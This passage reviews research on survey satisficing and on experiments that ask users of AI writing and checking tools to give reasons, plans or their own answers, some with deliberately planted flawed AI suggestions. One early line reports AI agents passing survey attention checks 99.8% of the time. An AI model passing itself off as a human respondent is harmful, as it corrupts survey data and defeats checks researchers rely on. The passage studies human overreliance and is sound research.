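An attention check might also make people more wary. Hauser and Schwarz reported in 2015 that people did better on trick questions after one. But the benefit doesn't seem to extend to ordinary survey questions. In *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (2016), Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues found that an earlier check didn't stop the surrounding questions from swaying people's answers.

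Attention checks are also becoming less useful for telling real people from AI agents. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites work by Westwood in which AI agents passed conventional checks 99.8% of the time.

Chatbots can respond to what a person has written. Paludan and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues in which a conversational survey reduced satisficing. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*. They asked roughly 1,800 Americans about national issues, the economy, their news sources and their jobs. A random third answered without follow-ups. For another third, a chatbot could ask one follow-up per question to get a more detailed or relevant answer.

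On the two opinion questions, coders who didn't know which group a person was in rated the answers with follow-ups as more specific and better explained. But people mostly used words that were already common in other people's answers, which suggests they added little new information. Interviews took six minutes on average instead of three, and the first follow-up made people 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to quit. The chatbot wasn't very selective and followed up on at least 96% of answers.

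For the last third, the chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. When it categorized people's reasons for thinking the economy was good or bad, 96% said yes, but human coders agreed with its choice only 67% of the time. Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, though people know better than coders what they meant. If an AI tool drafted a reason and asked the user to confirm it, many users would probably acquiesce in the same way.

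Follow-up questions tailored to each person may reveal no more about how they decide than standard ones. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), an AI model used interview transcripts to predict the decisions of 26 people. It was right 40.2% of the time when the follow-ups were tailored and 39.4% when everyone was asked the same four.

### Ranking the remedies

This ranking is based on the strength of the evidence that each remedy improves answers, with less weight given to signs of effort.

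1. **Easier wording.** Saris and colleagues measured the quality of the answers directly, in many countries. The benefit doesn't depend on persuading anyone to try harder.
2. **Chatbot follow-ups.** The trial by Barari and colleagues and the earlier one by Austin and colleagues were both large, and both found fuller explanations. This evidence applies only to written answers, and a fuller explanation isn't necessarily a truer one.
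3. **Commitment requests.** The improvement among graduates in the arithmetic test is too large to dismiss as chance, but the small Census Bureau trial found no clear benefit for written answers.
4. **Speeding warnings.** They have the most consistent effect on behavior of any remedy here, but there is little sign that they make answers more accurate.
5. **Messages about importance or checking.** People pay more attention after reading them, but the effect can fade, and Clifford and Jerit's results raise doubts about honesty.
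6. **Attention checks.** They can help researchers decide whose answers to distrust, but there is little evidence that they improve anyone's answers to ordinary questions.

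## Reviews and direct tests of the low-effort explanation

Warnings and promises can improve answers only if low effort was making them worse. Most survey experiments don't test this directly, so researchers must infer it. Roberts and colleagues checked how well nearly three decades of published results fit satisficing theory. Other researchers have looked for more direct signs of effort, such as how long people spend on hard questions.

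### Counting the evidence

Roberts and colleagues searched for work on surveys that used the word "satisficing" or cited one of the papers that introduced the theory. They found 3,581 records, or 1,526 after they removed duplicates and obviously irrelevant reports. Of these, 951 were articles in English-language journals. They then excluded:

- 544 articles that weren't about survey methods
- 55 that presented no data
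- 1 that they couldn't obtain
- 207 that mentioned satisficing only in passing
- 3 that journals formally published in 2016, after the review's cutoff.

This left 141 articles from 1987 to 2015, 92 of which used split-ballot or other survey experiments. For each behavior, the reviewers counted the articles with at least one significant result that fit the theory, meaning the behavior was more common when the task was harder or people were less able or motivated. They also counted those with at least one significant result in the opposite direction.

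| Behavior | Articles | For the theory | Against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option because of its position | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Saying "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Straightlining | 37 | 15 | 12 |

An article with mixed results can count both for and against the theory. If effort had nothing to do with a behavior, we would expect about equal numbers on each side. A split of 22 to 6 would then be very unlikely, but 8 to 6 or 15 to 12 could easily happen by chance. The evidence therefore supports the theory fairly well for option order and "don't know" answers, and barely at all for acquiescence and straightlining.

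Counting articles is a crude method because it ignores the size of each study and of the effect it found. Journals may also have rejected studies that found no effect. Roberts and colleagues didn't record null results separately for each behavior, but the table implies that at least 10 of the 24 articles on acquiescence and at least 10 of the 37 on straightlining found no significant effect in either direction.

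Classifying the articles also took some judgment, since many didn't set out to test the theory. Two reviewers coding the same article agreed only about two-thirds of the time on whether it had examined motivation.

### The missing interactions

Krosnick thought that difficulty, ability and motivation probably multiply each other's effects. Of the 141 articles, 64 examined more than one of these causes and so could have tested this, but only 32 reported a significant interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depended on another. (Sturgis and Brunton-Smith (2023), in *Personality and Survey Satisficing*, put the proportion at one in five, which is roughly 32 as a share of all 141 articles.)

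The missing interactions matter because they are the theory's most distinctive prediction, whereas many theories would predict worse answers to harder questions. They also matter to designers, because simplifying a prompt will help novices more than experts if the causes multiply, but will help both equally if the causes only add up.

Some of the 32 other studies may never have tested for an interaction, and others may have been too small to find one. Suppose 1,000 people answer either an easy or a hard version of a question. The standard error of the difference between the versions is about 3 percentage points. If 500 of these people are experts and 500 are novices, researchers can test for an interaction by comparing the difference among experts with the difference among novices, but the standard error of that comparison is about 6 points. They would need four times as many people to measure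 the interaction as precisely as the difference between versions.

As in the earlier example of tired lawyers and trainees, the result can also depend on how researchers compare the groups. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, give a real example. In a telephone survey, interviewers asked Americans whether their oil would all be used up in about 15 years or whether there would still be plenty in 25. These are the percentages who said "used up":

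| How certain people were | "Used up" read first | "Used up" read last |
|---|---|---|
| Very certain | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| Not very certain | 28.7% | 47.0% |

Changing the order of the options shifted uncertain people's answers by 18.3 percentage points and certain people's by 8.9. But the share answering "used up" more than doubled among certain people and rose by less than two-thirds among uncertain people. Krosnick and Schuman's test compared odds, which rose by similar factors in both groups (about 2.4 and 2.2), so they found no interaction between certainty and option order.

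Roberts and colleagues also criticize how researchers interpret results that don't fit the theory. When a study finds no effect, researchers usually conclude that people weren't satisficing in that survey, rather than that the theory is wrong or incomplete. No result can then count against the theory, because researchers can take more straightlining among tired people as support and explain its absence by saying the questions were easy enough. A fairer test would require researchers to say in advance which questions are hard and what result would count against the theory. Roberts and colleagues found little interest in such tests or in comparing satisficing with rival explanations.

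### People with strong opinions

Since people with firm opinions should find questions easier to answer, the theory suggests that changes in wording or order should affect them less.

Krosnick and Schuman tested whether changing a question has a larger effect on people with weaker opinions, using 27 experiments in national telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. After each question, interviewers asked how strongly people felt, how certain they were, or how important the issue was to them. The effect was larger among people with weaker opinions in 15 of 31 comparisons and smaller in the other 16. All four comparisons on acquiescence went against the prediction, though none of the differences was significant.

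The exception was the middle option. Adding "about the same as they are now" to a question about marijuana penalties raised middle answers by 23 points among people without strong feelings and by 9.5 points among people with strong feelings. Two similar experiments had the same pattern. This fits satisficing, but people without strong feelings may also be more likely to hold a moderate view.

Fewer people supported abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they had just answered a question about a serious defect in the baby. In 1979, this effect was 28 points among people who found abortion a difficult issue and 10 points among those who were very certain. This early result looked promising, but three repeats of the experiment found no significant difference in the size of the effect between the two groups.

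Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, added newer measures of attitude strength, such as how quickly people gave their opinions. No measure consistently predicted who would be affected by changes to a question, and combining the measures didn't help. Different measures predicted different effects. They concluded that the effects come from different mental processes, which makes it hard to explain them all by low effort. Similarly, AI tool users' tendencies to choose the top reason in a menu and to accept suggestions by default might have unrelated causes.

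### Speed and self-reported effort

Researchers can ask people how hard they tried, but only three of the 141 articles in the review used such a measure. People who answer a survey carelessly may also answer this question carelessly. Interviewers can also rate how cooperative each person was. Sturgis and Brunton-Smith describe a study by Laurison in which people with higher ratings gave fewer "don't know" answers. But hearing many "don't know" answers may lead an interviewer to give a lower rating.

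Response times don't depend on people's opinions of their own effort, but they are hard to interpret. *Determining Survey Satisficing of Online Longitudinal Survey Data* (2016) tracked how fast 2,138 people in a long-running AIDS study answered questions over nine visits. It looked for people who were speeding up and found this pattern only in the slowest group, who answered at about two words per second. The fastest group answered at about six words per second, but the researchers did not classify them as satisficing because they slowed down over time.

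Conrad and colleagues' limit for speeding warnings would have classified these groups very differently. The limit was 350 milliseconds per word, or just under three words per second, and the two faster groups, 62% of the participants, were faster than that on average. The studies may have counted words differently, but the contrast shows how much the definition of satisficing can affect who is classified as satisficing.

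Slow answers can be careless too. In their online supplement, Read and colleagues (2021) describe a "slow inattentive" group. Over 40% of this group left the survey for at least ten minutes at some point, compared with none of the attentive group. The researchers used response times to identify the groups, so this isn't independent proof of inattention.

Whether people slow down on harder questions might be a better measure than their average speed. Suppose two people both average six seconds per question. One spends three seconds on easy questions and nine on hard ones, while the other spends six on everything. The second person is more likely to be saving effort.

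Hernandez and colleagues combined this kind of adjustment with average speed in three questionnaires from the Understanding America Study, a large internet panel. Each questionnaire had between 1,616 and 5,321 respondents. In each, they identified a group of weak satisficers, who made up 3% to 9% of the sample. These people did well on easy attention checks but poorly on checks that required reading long instructions. They also generally scored lower on cognitive ability and on traits related to motivation, such as conscientiousness.

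This is some of the best evidence for weak satisficing, because the signs of low effort are consistent with each other and match two of the causes the theory proposes. The researchers found no group of strong satisficers, though such people may be less likely to stay in a long-running panel. A weak satisficer might notice an absurd AI suggestion but miss an error in the middle of a long explanation.

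### Personality and ability

Sturgis and Brunton-Smith tested whether conscientious and agreeable people satisfice less. They used interviews with 36,817 people in Britain's main household panel study and an online election survey of about 25,000 people. For each satisficing behavior, they looked at which respondents were in the top tenth.

In the household study, about 12% of people with very low conscientiousness used the midpoint heavily, compared with about 6% of those with very high conscientiousness. The figures for agreeableness were similar. (One passage in the paper reverses the direction, but its statistical estimates are clear.) Differences in straightlining were smaller. After adjusting for age, education and other factors, the researchers found that neither trait predicted "don't know" answers in this study. They suggest that these answers may often reflect real uncertainty.

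The researchers argue that personality probably causes these differences, since an unmeasured factor would have to be very influential to explain them away. But the personality scores also came from questionnaires, and in the household study both traits averaged about 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Anyone who habitually chose the midpoint would score 4 and so look less conscientious and less agreeable than average, which could account for some of the link between personality and midpoint answers. The link was weaker in the election survey, whose members had answered the personality questions on an earlier occasion.

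The household study also measured ability directly, by asking people to remember ten words, repeatedly subtract seven from a number, name as many animals as possible in a minute, and solve number problems. Higher scores predicted fewer "don't know" and midpoint answers and slightly less straightlining, even among people with the same education. Of the 64 studies of ability in the 2019 review, 59 used rough substitutes such as education or age. Sturgis and Brunton-Smith think this explains why many of them found no effect. But they acknowledge that people who make little effort on a survey may also make little effort on the tests, which would exaggerate the connection.

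A German experiment gives less support to the theory. Kraemer and colleagues used six split-ballot experiments in each wave of their panel. These are the results for the 271 people who answered the same questions in all six waves:

| Question | What the researchers varied | Size of effect, in points | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Order of options | 14 to 28 | 6 waves |
| Trust in people | Order of options | −4 to 12 | 1 wave |
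| Women in politics | Agree/disagree format | 3 to 17 | 4 waves |
| Causes of crime | Agree/disagree format | 0 to 14 | 4 waves |
| Courts | Offering "don't know" | 9 to 18 | 6 waves |
| Smart leaders | Offering "don't know" | 11 to 22 | 6 waves |

In the last wave, the researchers tested whether these effects were smaller among people with more education, people who did better on three calculation puzzles, or people who enjoyed thinking. They found no significant differences and said this contradicted the usual assumption about ability.

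The result is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the test was imprecise. The margin of error for the puzzles is wide enough that people who solved all three might have shown no effect, or an effect about twice as large as that among people who solved none.

*The benefits of in situ reporting*, the 2026 study of transit riders, also found no interaction. Asking riders during a trip instead of afterwards had much the same effect on speeding and straightlining whether or not they were traveling at rush hour.

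### Whether the same groups answer poorly everywhere

In a study published by Statistics Canada, Bais and colleagues compared ten Dutch surveys and found no age or education group that answered poorly across all of them. Contrary to the theory, in several surveys more educated people chose early options more often, and young and less educated people chose them less often. Young and less educated people did give more "don't know" answers in several surveys, as the theory predicts.

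The result for early options is weaker than one from a split ballot. The researchers counted how often people chose those options, and the options may have been true of more educated people.

The survey made a large difference. Among people aged 65 to 74, straightlining rates ranged from 2% in one survey to 36% in another. Bais and colleagues therefore advise against adapting surveys in general to people's cognitive ability. Individuals may still have lasting habits, so an AI company would do better to look at a user's own record than assume less educated users will be careless.

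### Which behaviors to expect in AI tools

The findings on "don't know" answers are the safest to apply to another setting. People reliably use the option when a survey offers it, and the review found that they generally use it more under the conditions the theory describes. A designer who adds a "not sure" button can expect users to press it, especially on hard suggestions, though some of them will be truly unsure rather than avoiding effort.

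The evidence that option order affects answers is also fairly solid, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the question. In the German panel, order mattered in every wave for the housing question but in only one wave for the trust question, so designers can't assume it will matter in their own menu of reasons.

Acquiescence is common enough that asking users "Do you agree?" will probably produce some automatic yeses, but the evidence doesn't justify predicting that tired users or novices will give more of them. Straightlining is the least reliable sign of low effort, because identical ratings can be a reasonable answer. A row of identical confidence ratings is a reason to look at the user's decisions, but not a measure of effort.

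The review barely covers thin written reasons, the behavior most relevant to justification prompts. Only 8 of the 141 articles examined the length of answers to open-ended questions, and Roberts and colleagues didn't count how many of those 8 supported the theory. The prediction that users will write stock reasons therefore depends mainly on individual experiments, such as those in which people wrote less when a question came late in a questionnaire or when they had to answer.

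## Experiments that require AI users to give reasons

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 directly test required reasoning prompts in AI tools. In most, researchers planted mistakes in the AI's output so they could measure both what users wrote and whether their decisions improved.

### Four good suggestions and four bad ones

The experiment by Tao and colleagues took place during class. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal on how to use data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then suggested eight revisions to each draft. The researchers had designed four of these to be sound. The other four each had a different flaw:

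- a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references
- an irrelevant data source
- an illogical interpretation of possible results
- a structure that put the hypothesis after a long background section.

The first author checked 152 of the suggestions and found that 147 were as intended. All students saw a note that AI content can contain mistakes.

One randomly chosen group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another 64 did the same, but had to write a brief reason for every acceptance and rejection.

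| | No reasons | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion each, and they did better on all four types of flaw. They also accepted slightly more sound suggestions, though that difference could be due to chance. The difference in how many students accepted every suggestion just missed statistical significance (p = 0.068).

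The drop in the number of students who accepted everything explains only part of the improvement. Students who did not accept everything accepted about 49% of the flawed suggestions without the requirement to give reasons and 30% with it.

A third group of 62 students first chose whether to accept all the suggestions, none or some, much as in a commercial writing assistant. In this group, 32% accepted all eight, almost the same as among students who decided on each suggestion separately without giving reasons. Extra clicks alone therefore seem to do little. (A software error stopped students who chose "some" from picking more than one suggestion, so the researchers could use only their first choice.)

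Whether requiring reasons is worth the effort depends partly on how often suggestions are flawed. Half were flawed in this experiment, which Tao and colleagues say is far more than current models produce. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without, a difference of about three minutes. For that extra time, the average student avoided about one flawed suggestion. If only one suggestion in ten were flawed and the requirement worked equally well, students would spend about 15 extra minutes per flawed suggestion avoided, which might be worthwhile for a contract but probably not for an email.

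### Thin reasons and better decisions

Many of the students' reasons were perfunctory. Vague approval was the most common reason for accepting each type of flawed suggestion. Other students relied on a general rule, such as "extra evidence always nice" for the fictitious theory, without checking whether it applied. Seven reasons for accepting the unsuitable structure echoed the AI's claims that the structure would improve flow or readability. This fits the expectation that AI users will borrow a reason from the tool if it offers one.

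Some students wrote "Not really necessary" about all four flawed suggestions. A survey researcher might classify this as straightlining, but the students were right to reject all four. They may have had a good reason that they didn't want to type, or they may have rejected sound suggestions just as casually.

Students who rejected a flawed suggestion often missed the flaw. These are the numbers of written reasons of each kind, some of which also gave other grounds:

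| Flaw | Reasons that identified it | Most common other reason for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious theory | 14 | Contradicts the argument or is irrelevant to it (24) |
| Irrelevant data source | 20 | Unnecessary (16) |
| Illogical interpretation | 22 | Unnecessary (8) |
| Unsuitable structure | 9 | Unnecessary (12) |

Of the 24 students who objected that the fictitious theory didn't fit their argument, 18 gave no other reason. One asked why they would offer evidence against their own side. Tao and colleagues point out that good academic writing includes counterarguments, so the same reasoning could lead a student to reject a sound suggestion. The students who noticed the factual problem had looked up the theory or journal, compared the claim with what they already knew, or simply doubted it.

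The requirement was better at reducing overreliance than at recording good reasoning, but Tao and colleagues can't tell whether putting a reason into words caused the improvement. Students who had to write also spent longer on the task, and being asked for a reason may have made them suspect that some suggestions were bad. The researchers doubt that suspicion fully explains the improvement, because students didn't accept fewer sound suggestions. This makes blanket distrust unlikely, but suspicion may still have led students to look more closely and better distinguish good suggestions from bad ones.

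Students can spend longer on a decision without being more careful. Those who wrote reasons and accepted everything took a median of 123 seconds, about as long as the more selective students who wrote nothing. To separate the effect of thinking from the effect of time, Tao and colleagues suggest adding a group that has to write something equally long without evaluating the suggestion. For example, students could describe their own draft. If this group also accepted fewer flawed suggestions, the extra time or the interruption might explain much of the benefit.

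The activity was ungraded, so students had little incentive to write good reasons. Tao and colleagues also didn't test whether the revised proposals were better.

### When only disagreeing takes extra work

In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants checked an AI's emissions figures in ten tables, one figure per table. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. A random half of participants had to correct any figure they marked as wrong, so they could avoid extra work by agreeing with the AI. The main results cover the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

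The half of participants who were required to give reasons missed more of the AI's errors but made fewer needless changes to correct figures. Overall, they were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the other half.

This looks like follow-up avoidance. People who must do extra work to disagree may wait until they are more confident that the AI is wrong, so they accept more errors but also change fewer correct figures. Tao and colleagues' students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, and they became better at distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones, not just more willing to accept them.

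Another possible explanation for the fall in needless changes is that the requirement made people check their work, as a designer would hope. Someone who has to find the right value may search the table again and discover that the AI was correct. But this wouldn't explain why people missed more errors, which fits avoidance better.

Beck and colleagues report in their abstract that the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but not that people also made fewer needless changes or that accuracy didn't fall. In the results section, they describe only a "weak tendency" to avoid work. After adjusting for participants' characteristics and time taken, they still found fewer corrections but no difference in accuracy. With 2,784 participants, even a small effect can be statistically significant. The number of corrections is also a poor measure of engagement,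 because someone who checks a figure carefully and rightly leaves it alone makes no correction.

Whether such a requirement is harmful depends on how often the AI is wrong and how costly each kind of mistake is. Suppose that it makes reviewers miss 3 more of every 100 wrong figures and needlessly change 9 fewer of every 100 correct ones. These are the effects on 700 figures:

| | AI wrong on 400 | AI wrong on 70 |
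|---|---|---|
| Extra errors missed | 12 | 2 |
| Needless changes avoided | 27 | 57 |
| Extra correct decisions | 15 | 55 |

In the first case, which has the same mix of right and wrong figures as the experiment, accuracy rises by about 2 percentage points. But if missing an error is ten times as bad as making a needless change, the reviewers do more harm than good, because 12 missed errors are as bad as 120 needless changes. In the second case, they still do more good than harm. A hospital that worries mainly about missed errors should therefore be more wary of this kind of requirement than a company checking a very accurate AI.

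Low effort doesn't explain most of the mistakes in this experiment well. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a figure for the wrong year or type of emissions, but only 31% of those they couldn't recognize without understanding the reporting rules. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus didn't help because people may already have been doing their best, or because £0.75 for the most accurate tenth may have been too little or seemed out of reach.

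Beck and colleagues also infer that straightlining was rare, because accuracy varied greatly from table to table. Someone who marked every figure as correct would do so however difficult the table was. They note that the task may have been too short for tiredness to have much effect.

Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more than the bonus. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI at least a week earlier, and those who viewed it more favorably missed more errors. This fits the idea that some people agree because they trust the source. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes at random, so they can't be sure trust caused the difference.

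Beck and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to agree by having one group judge the AI's figures and a second group correct the ones the first group flags. Agreeing would then no longer save the first group any work. The same approach could work for written reasons, but the second group would have to guess why the first had rejected a suggestion.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Some AI tools show users a plan before producing a document or carrying out a task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans in AI-Assisted Writing* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help users notice mistakes. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and restructuring the minutes of a meeting. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a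 missing step, and the corresponding draft had the same error.

The researchers assigned people to four groups. The first had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it, from a list or in their own words. The second had to choose the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. The third answered both kinds of question, and the fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

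Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. The group that answered it had the lowest rate of overreliance, but its rate differed significantly only from that of the group that answered the what-if question. The experiment didn't show a significant reduction compared with clicking "Proceed", which is the comparison a designer would need.

The paper's statistical model appears to contradict this result. It is supposed to estimate how often people judged the AI's work accurately, after adjusting for the task and personal characteristics:

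| Group | Rank in the unadjusted results | Accuracy according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st (most accurate) | 33% |
| Both questions | 2nd | 42% |
| No question | 3rd | 52% |
| What-if | 4th (least accurate) | 58% |

The model puts the groups in exactly the opposite order. It also suggests people did better on tasks with errors, although the unadjusted results show they did worse. The simplest explanation is that the percentages are really rates of inaccurate judgments. The assumptions group would then have been right about 67% of the time and the control group 48%. But the paper reports conflicting results on whether the difference between these two groups is significant, so even this correction wouldn't settle the matter.

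Dropout could also have affected the comparison. The assumptions group ended with 45 people and the control group with 60, a difference Ghosh and colleagues attribute to people leaving before the end. If the groups started out about equal, the assumptions group lost roughly 15 more people, and those who stayed may have been more patient.

The measure of overreliance also depends on what people wrote. Someone who noticed an error but didn't bother to mention it would count as having missed it. A question about the plan might therefore improve the score by giving people something to write about, even if it didn't help them notice more errors.

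There is better evidence that people took the questions seriously. The assumptions group had to answer about only one step of the plan but on average answered about several. People who answered the what-if question tended to choose steps that were central to the task, which suggests they weren't clicking at random. But the researchers had offered a bonus for high-quality feedback, so users who aren't offered one might do less.

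In separate interviews, the researchers watched 12 people try the questions and asked them to think aloud. Many went back to the source material to answer, including some who had barely looked at it before. One had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, this person realized that the plan relied on information the AI didn't have. Two others found that question annoying or saw no benefit in it.

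### Planning before the AI writes

A required reasoning prompt can also come before the AI has produced anything. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 American workers to write two business briefs with an AI assistant. One was about a four-day week for city employees, and the other was about introducing hybrid work at a large company.

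For the first brief, a randomly chosen group used a version of the assistant that responded to their initial request with planning questions about who would read the brief, what it should achieve and how detailed it should be. A second set of questions covered the analysis, the structure and the issues to consider. The assistant used the answers to write the draft. The control group used an ordinary chat window, as everyone did for the second brief.

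| | Planning questions | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on first brief | 28 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Mental workload, first brief (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Average time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental workload, second brief (1 to 10) | 4.1 | 3.9 |

An AI judge rated the briefs from 1 to 4. People who had used the planning questions scored about 0.09 points higher on the first brief and 0.07 higher on the second, even though they no longer had the questions. These effects are fairly small, between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation. Human raters scored 107 of the briefs and found a larger advantage, about 0.4 points on each task. But they saw the original formatting, which the researchers had removed for the AI judge because it seemed to influence the scores.

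On the first brief, the planning questions may have helped partly by giving the AI better instructions. This can't explain the result for the second brief, when both groups used the same assistant and took about the same time. Kewenig and colleagues think the group that had used the planning questions had learned to give the AI clearer instructions. They scored that group's instructions for the second brief at an average of 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1 for the control group's.

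For the second brief, 119 of the 297 participants still took a shortcut by pasting in much of the task's wording as their instructions, although the researchers had offered £20 bonuses for the best briefs. This included 37% of those who had used the planning questions and 44% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers gave all these people a score of zero for their instructions. We calculate from their figures that the others averaged 22.8 if they had used the planning questions and 19.7 if they hadn't. Pasting the task can be a sensible way to tell the AI what to do, but it shows very little planning.

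The planning questions may also have helped people remember their work. Three days later, 65% of those who had used them could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the control group. But only 159 people answered the follow-up survey, and naming a topic is a very basic test of memory.

Although the planning questions helped, people who had used them rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people tended to dislike the steps that most reduced overreliance. A company that relies on satisfaction ratings might therefore remove a prompt that improves its employees' work. But low ratings don't prove that a prompt is useful, because people also dislike pointless steps.

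### Making an answer more than a formality

These experiments offer some clues about which features of a prompt lead people to think, but they differ in too many ways to settle the question. None of them separately varied the wording of the prompt, who checks the answer and what happens to it.

One option is to require similar work for every choice. Tao and colleagues did this and found better decisions, while Beck and colleagues added work to only one choice and found signs of avoidance. The tasks were very different, though, and entering a number isn't the same as explaining a decision. A better test would use one task and randomly require reasons for accepting, rejecting, both or neither.

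Specific questions may also help. A question about an assumption in the plan, for example, sends users back to a particular step. Tao and colleagues recommend asking students what they should evaluate in a suggestion and what evidence they need before accepting it. For the fictitious theory, a tool could ask, "Where did you check that this reference exists?" Only a minority of their students had questioned whether the theory was real, so the question would direct attention to the problem they most often overlooked. But the designer has to anticipate the type of error, and users can still lie in their answers.

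Users also have more reason to answer carefully if the tool uses their answer. With Kewenig and colleagues' planning questions, a user who chose the wrong audience could get a brief written for the wrong reader. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the AI made the same revision whether the student's reason was thoughtful or empty. This is a plausible explanation for more serious engagement, but these experiments didn't test it separately.

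Another approach is to check the reason before letting the user continue. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a programming tool that blocks AI-written code until the user explains how the code works. If the explanation is too weak, the tool shows what is missing and makes the user try again. For example, a user may see a message that they have named the variables but haven't explained why the code needs a particular function.

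This makes "seems reasonable" useless as an answer, but a user could ask another chatbot for a better one. The experiment compared 26 people using this tool with 26 who had unrestricted AI and 26 who had none. No group wrote explanations without having them checked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of writing.

A teacher can instead question students after they submit their work. In the course described in *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI examiner questioned each student about their own code for 16 minutes and gave a grade. The scores were unrelated to the quality of the submitted code but did reflect students' performance across their degree. This suggests that follow-up questions can reveal differences in understanding that aren't visible in the finished work. The result doesn't show whether students who expect such an exam make better decisions about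 AI suggestions.

Better prompts can't replace knowledge of the subject. Tao and colleagues' students were more likely to recognize a fictitious theory if they knew something about theories of learning. The researchers worry that requiring reasons will mainly help students who are already well prepared, and so widen the gap between them and other students. They couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous and they hadn't measured what students knew beforehand. If they are right, a student who doesn't know enough to judge a suggestion needs a source to consult more than extra space to write reasons.

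### Using the same prompt again and again

In the experiments by Tao, Beck, Ghosh, Kewenig and their colleagues, participants made all their decisions in a single session. But someone who uses an AI tool at work might see the same prompt dozens of times a week. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues that prompts may lose their effect as users learn to answer them without thinking, and that users may come to depend on the prompts and stop questioning the AI on their own.

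There are no trial data on these predictions, but the first fits survey evidence that people write less as a questionnaire goes on. The second is harder to reconcile with Kewenig and colleagues' results, because people gave the AI better instructions after the planning questions were removed. But they had used the questions for only one brief, too little time to come to depend on them.

Tao and colleagues also mention a Saudi writing course, studied by Alshehri and colleagues, in which students logged their AI use and justified what they accepted or rejected. The students' writing became more fluent, and they rated their own critical thinking more highly. But the course also taught them a method for working with AI, so the logs may not have caused the improvement.

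A trial lasting several weeks could give a randomly chosen group of users a box for typing their reasons and plant a few flawed suggestions in both early and late sessions. If users' reasons became less detailed but they continued to reject the flawed suggestions, the box would still be preventing mistakes. If they began accepting as many flawed suggestions as users without the box, the extra typing would no longer have that benefit.

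## Experiments that ask AI users for their own answer or their confidence

Users can enter an answer or a confidence rating much faster than they can write a reason. This makes these prompts suitable for tools that people use all day, but also easy to complete without thinking.

### Delaying the AI's suggestion

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported the best-known experiment on forcing people to think before they accept AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each meal and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

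Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Three forcing designs held it back in different ways:

- people made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer
- people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button
- people had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
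| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Forcing made no difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% with forcing. People in the forcing designs probably rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones.

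The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is what helped, and a 30-second wait may work just as well.

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex but didn't trust or like them significantly less. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly that people who trusted and liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. This correlation could simply mean that skeptical people catch more mistakes.

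The researchers also compared people who enjoy hard thinking with those who don't. Satisficing theory treats this enjoyment as a source of motivation. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% in the half of the sample who enjoyed thinking more. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. This is fairly weak evidence that people who enjoy thinking benefit more, because the researchers tested the two halves separately instead of comparing their gains directly. The share who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong also rose by similar amounts in both halves (21 and 17 percentage points).

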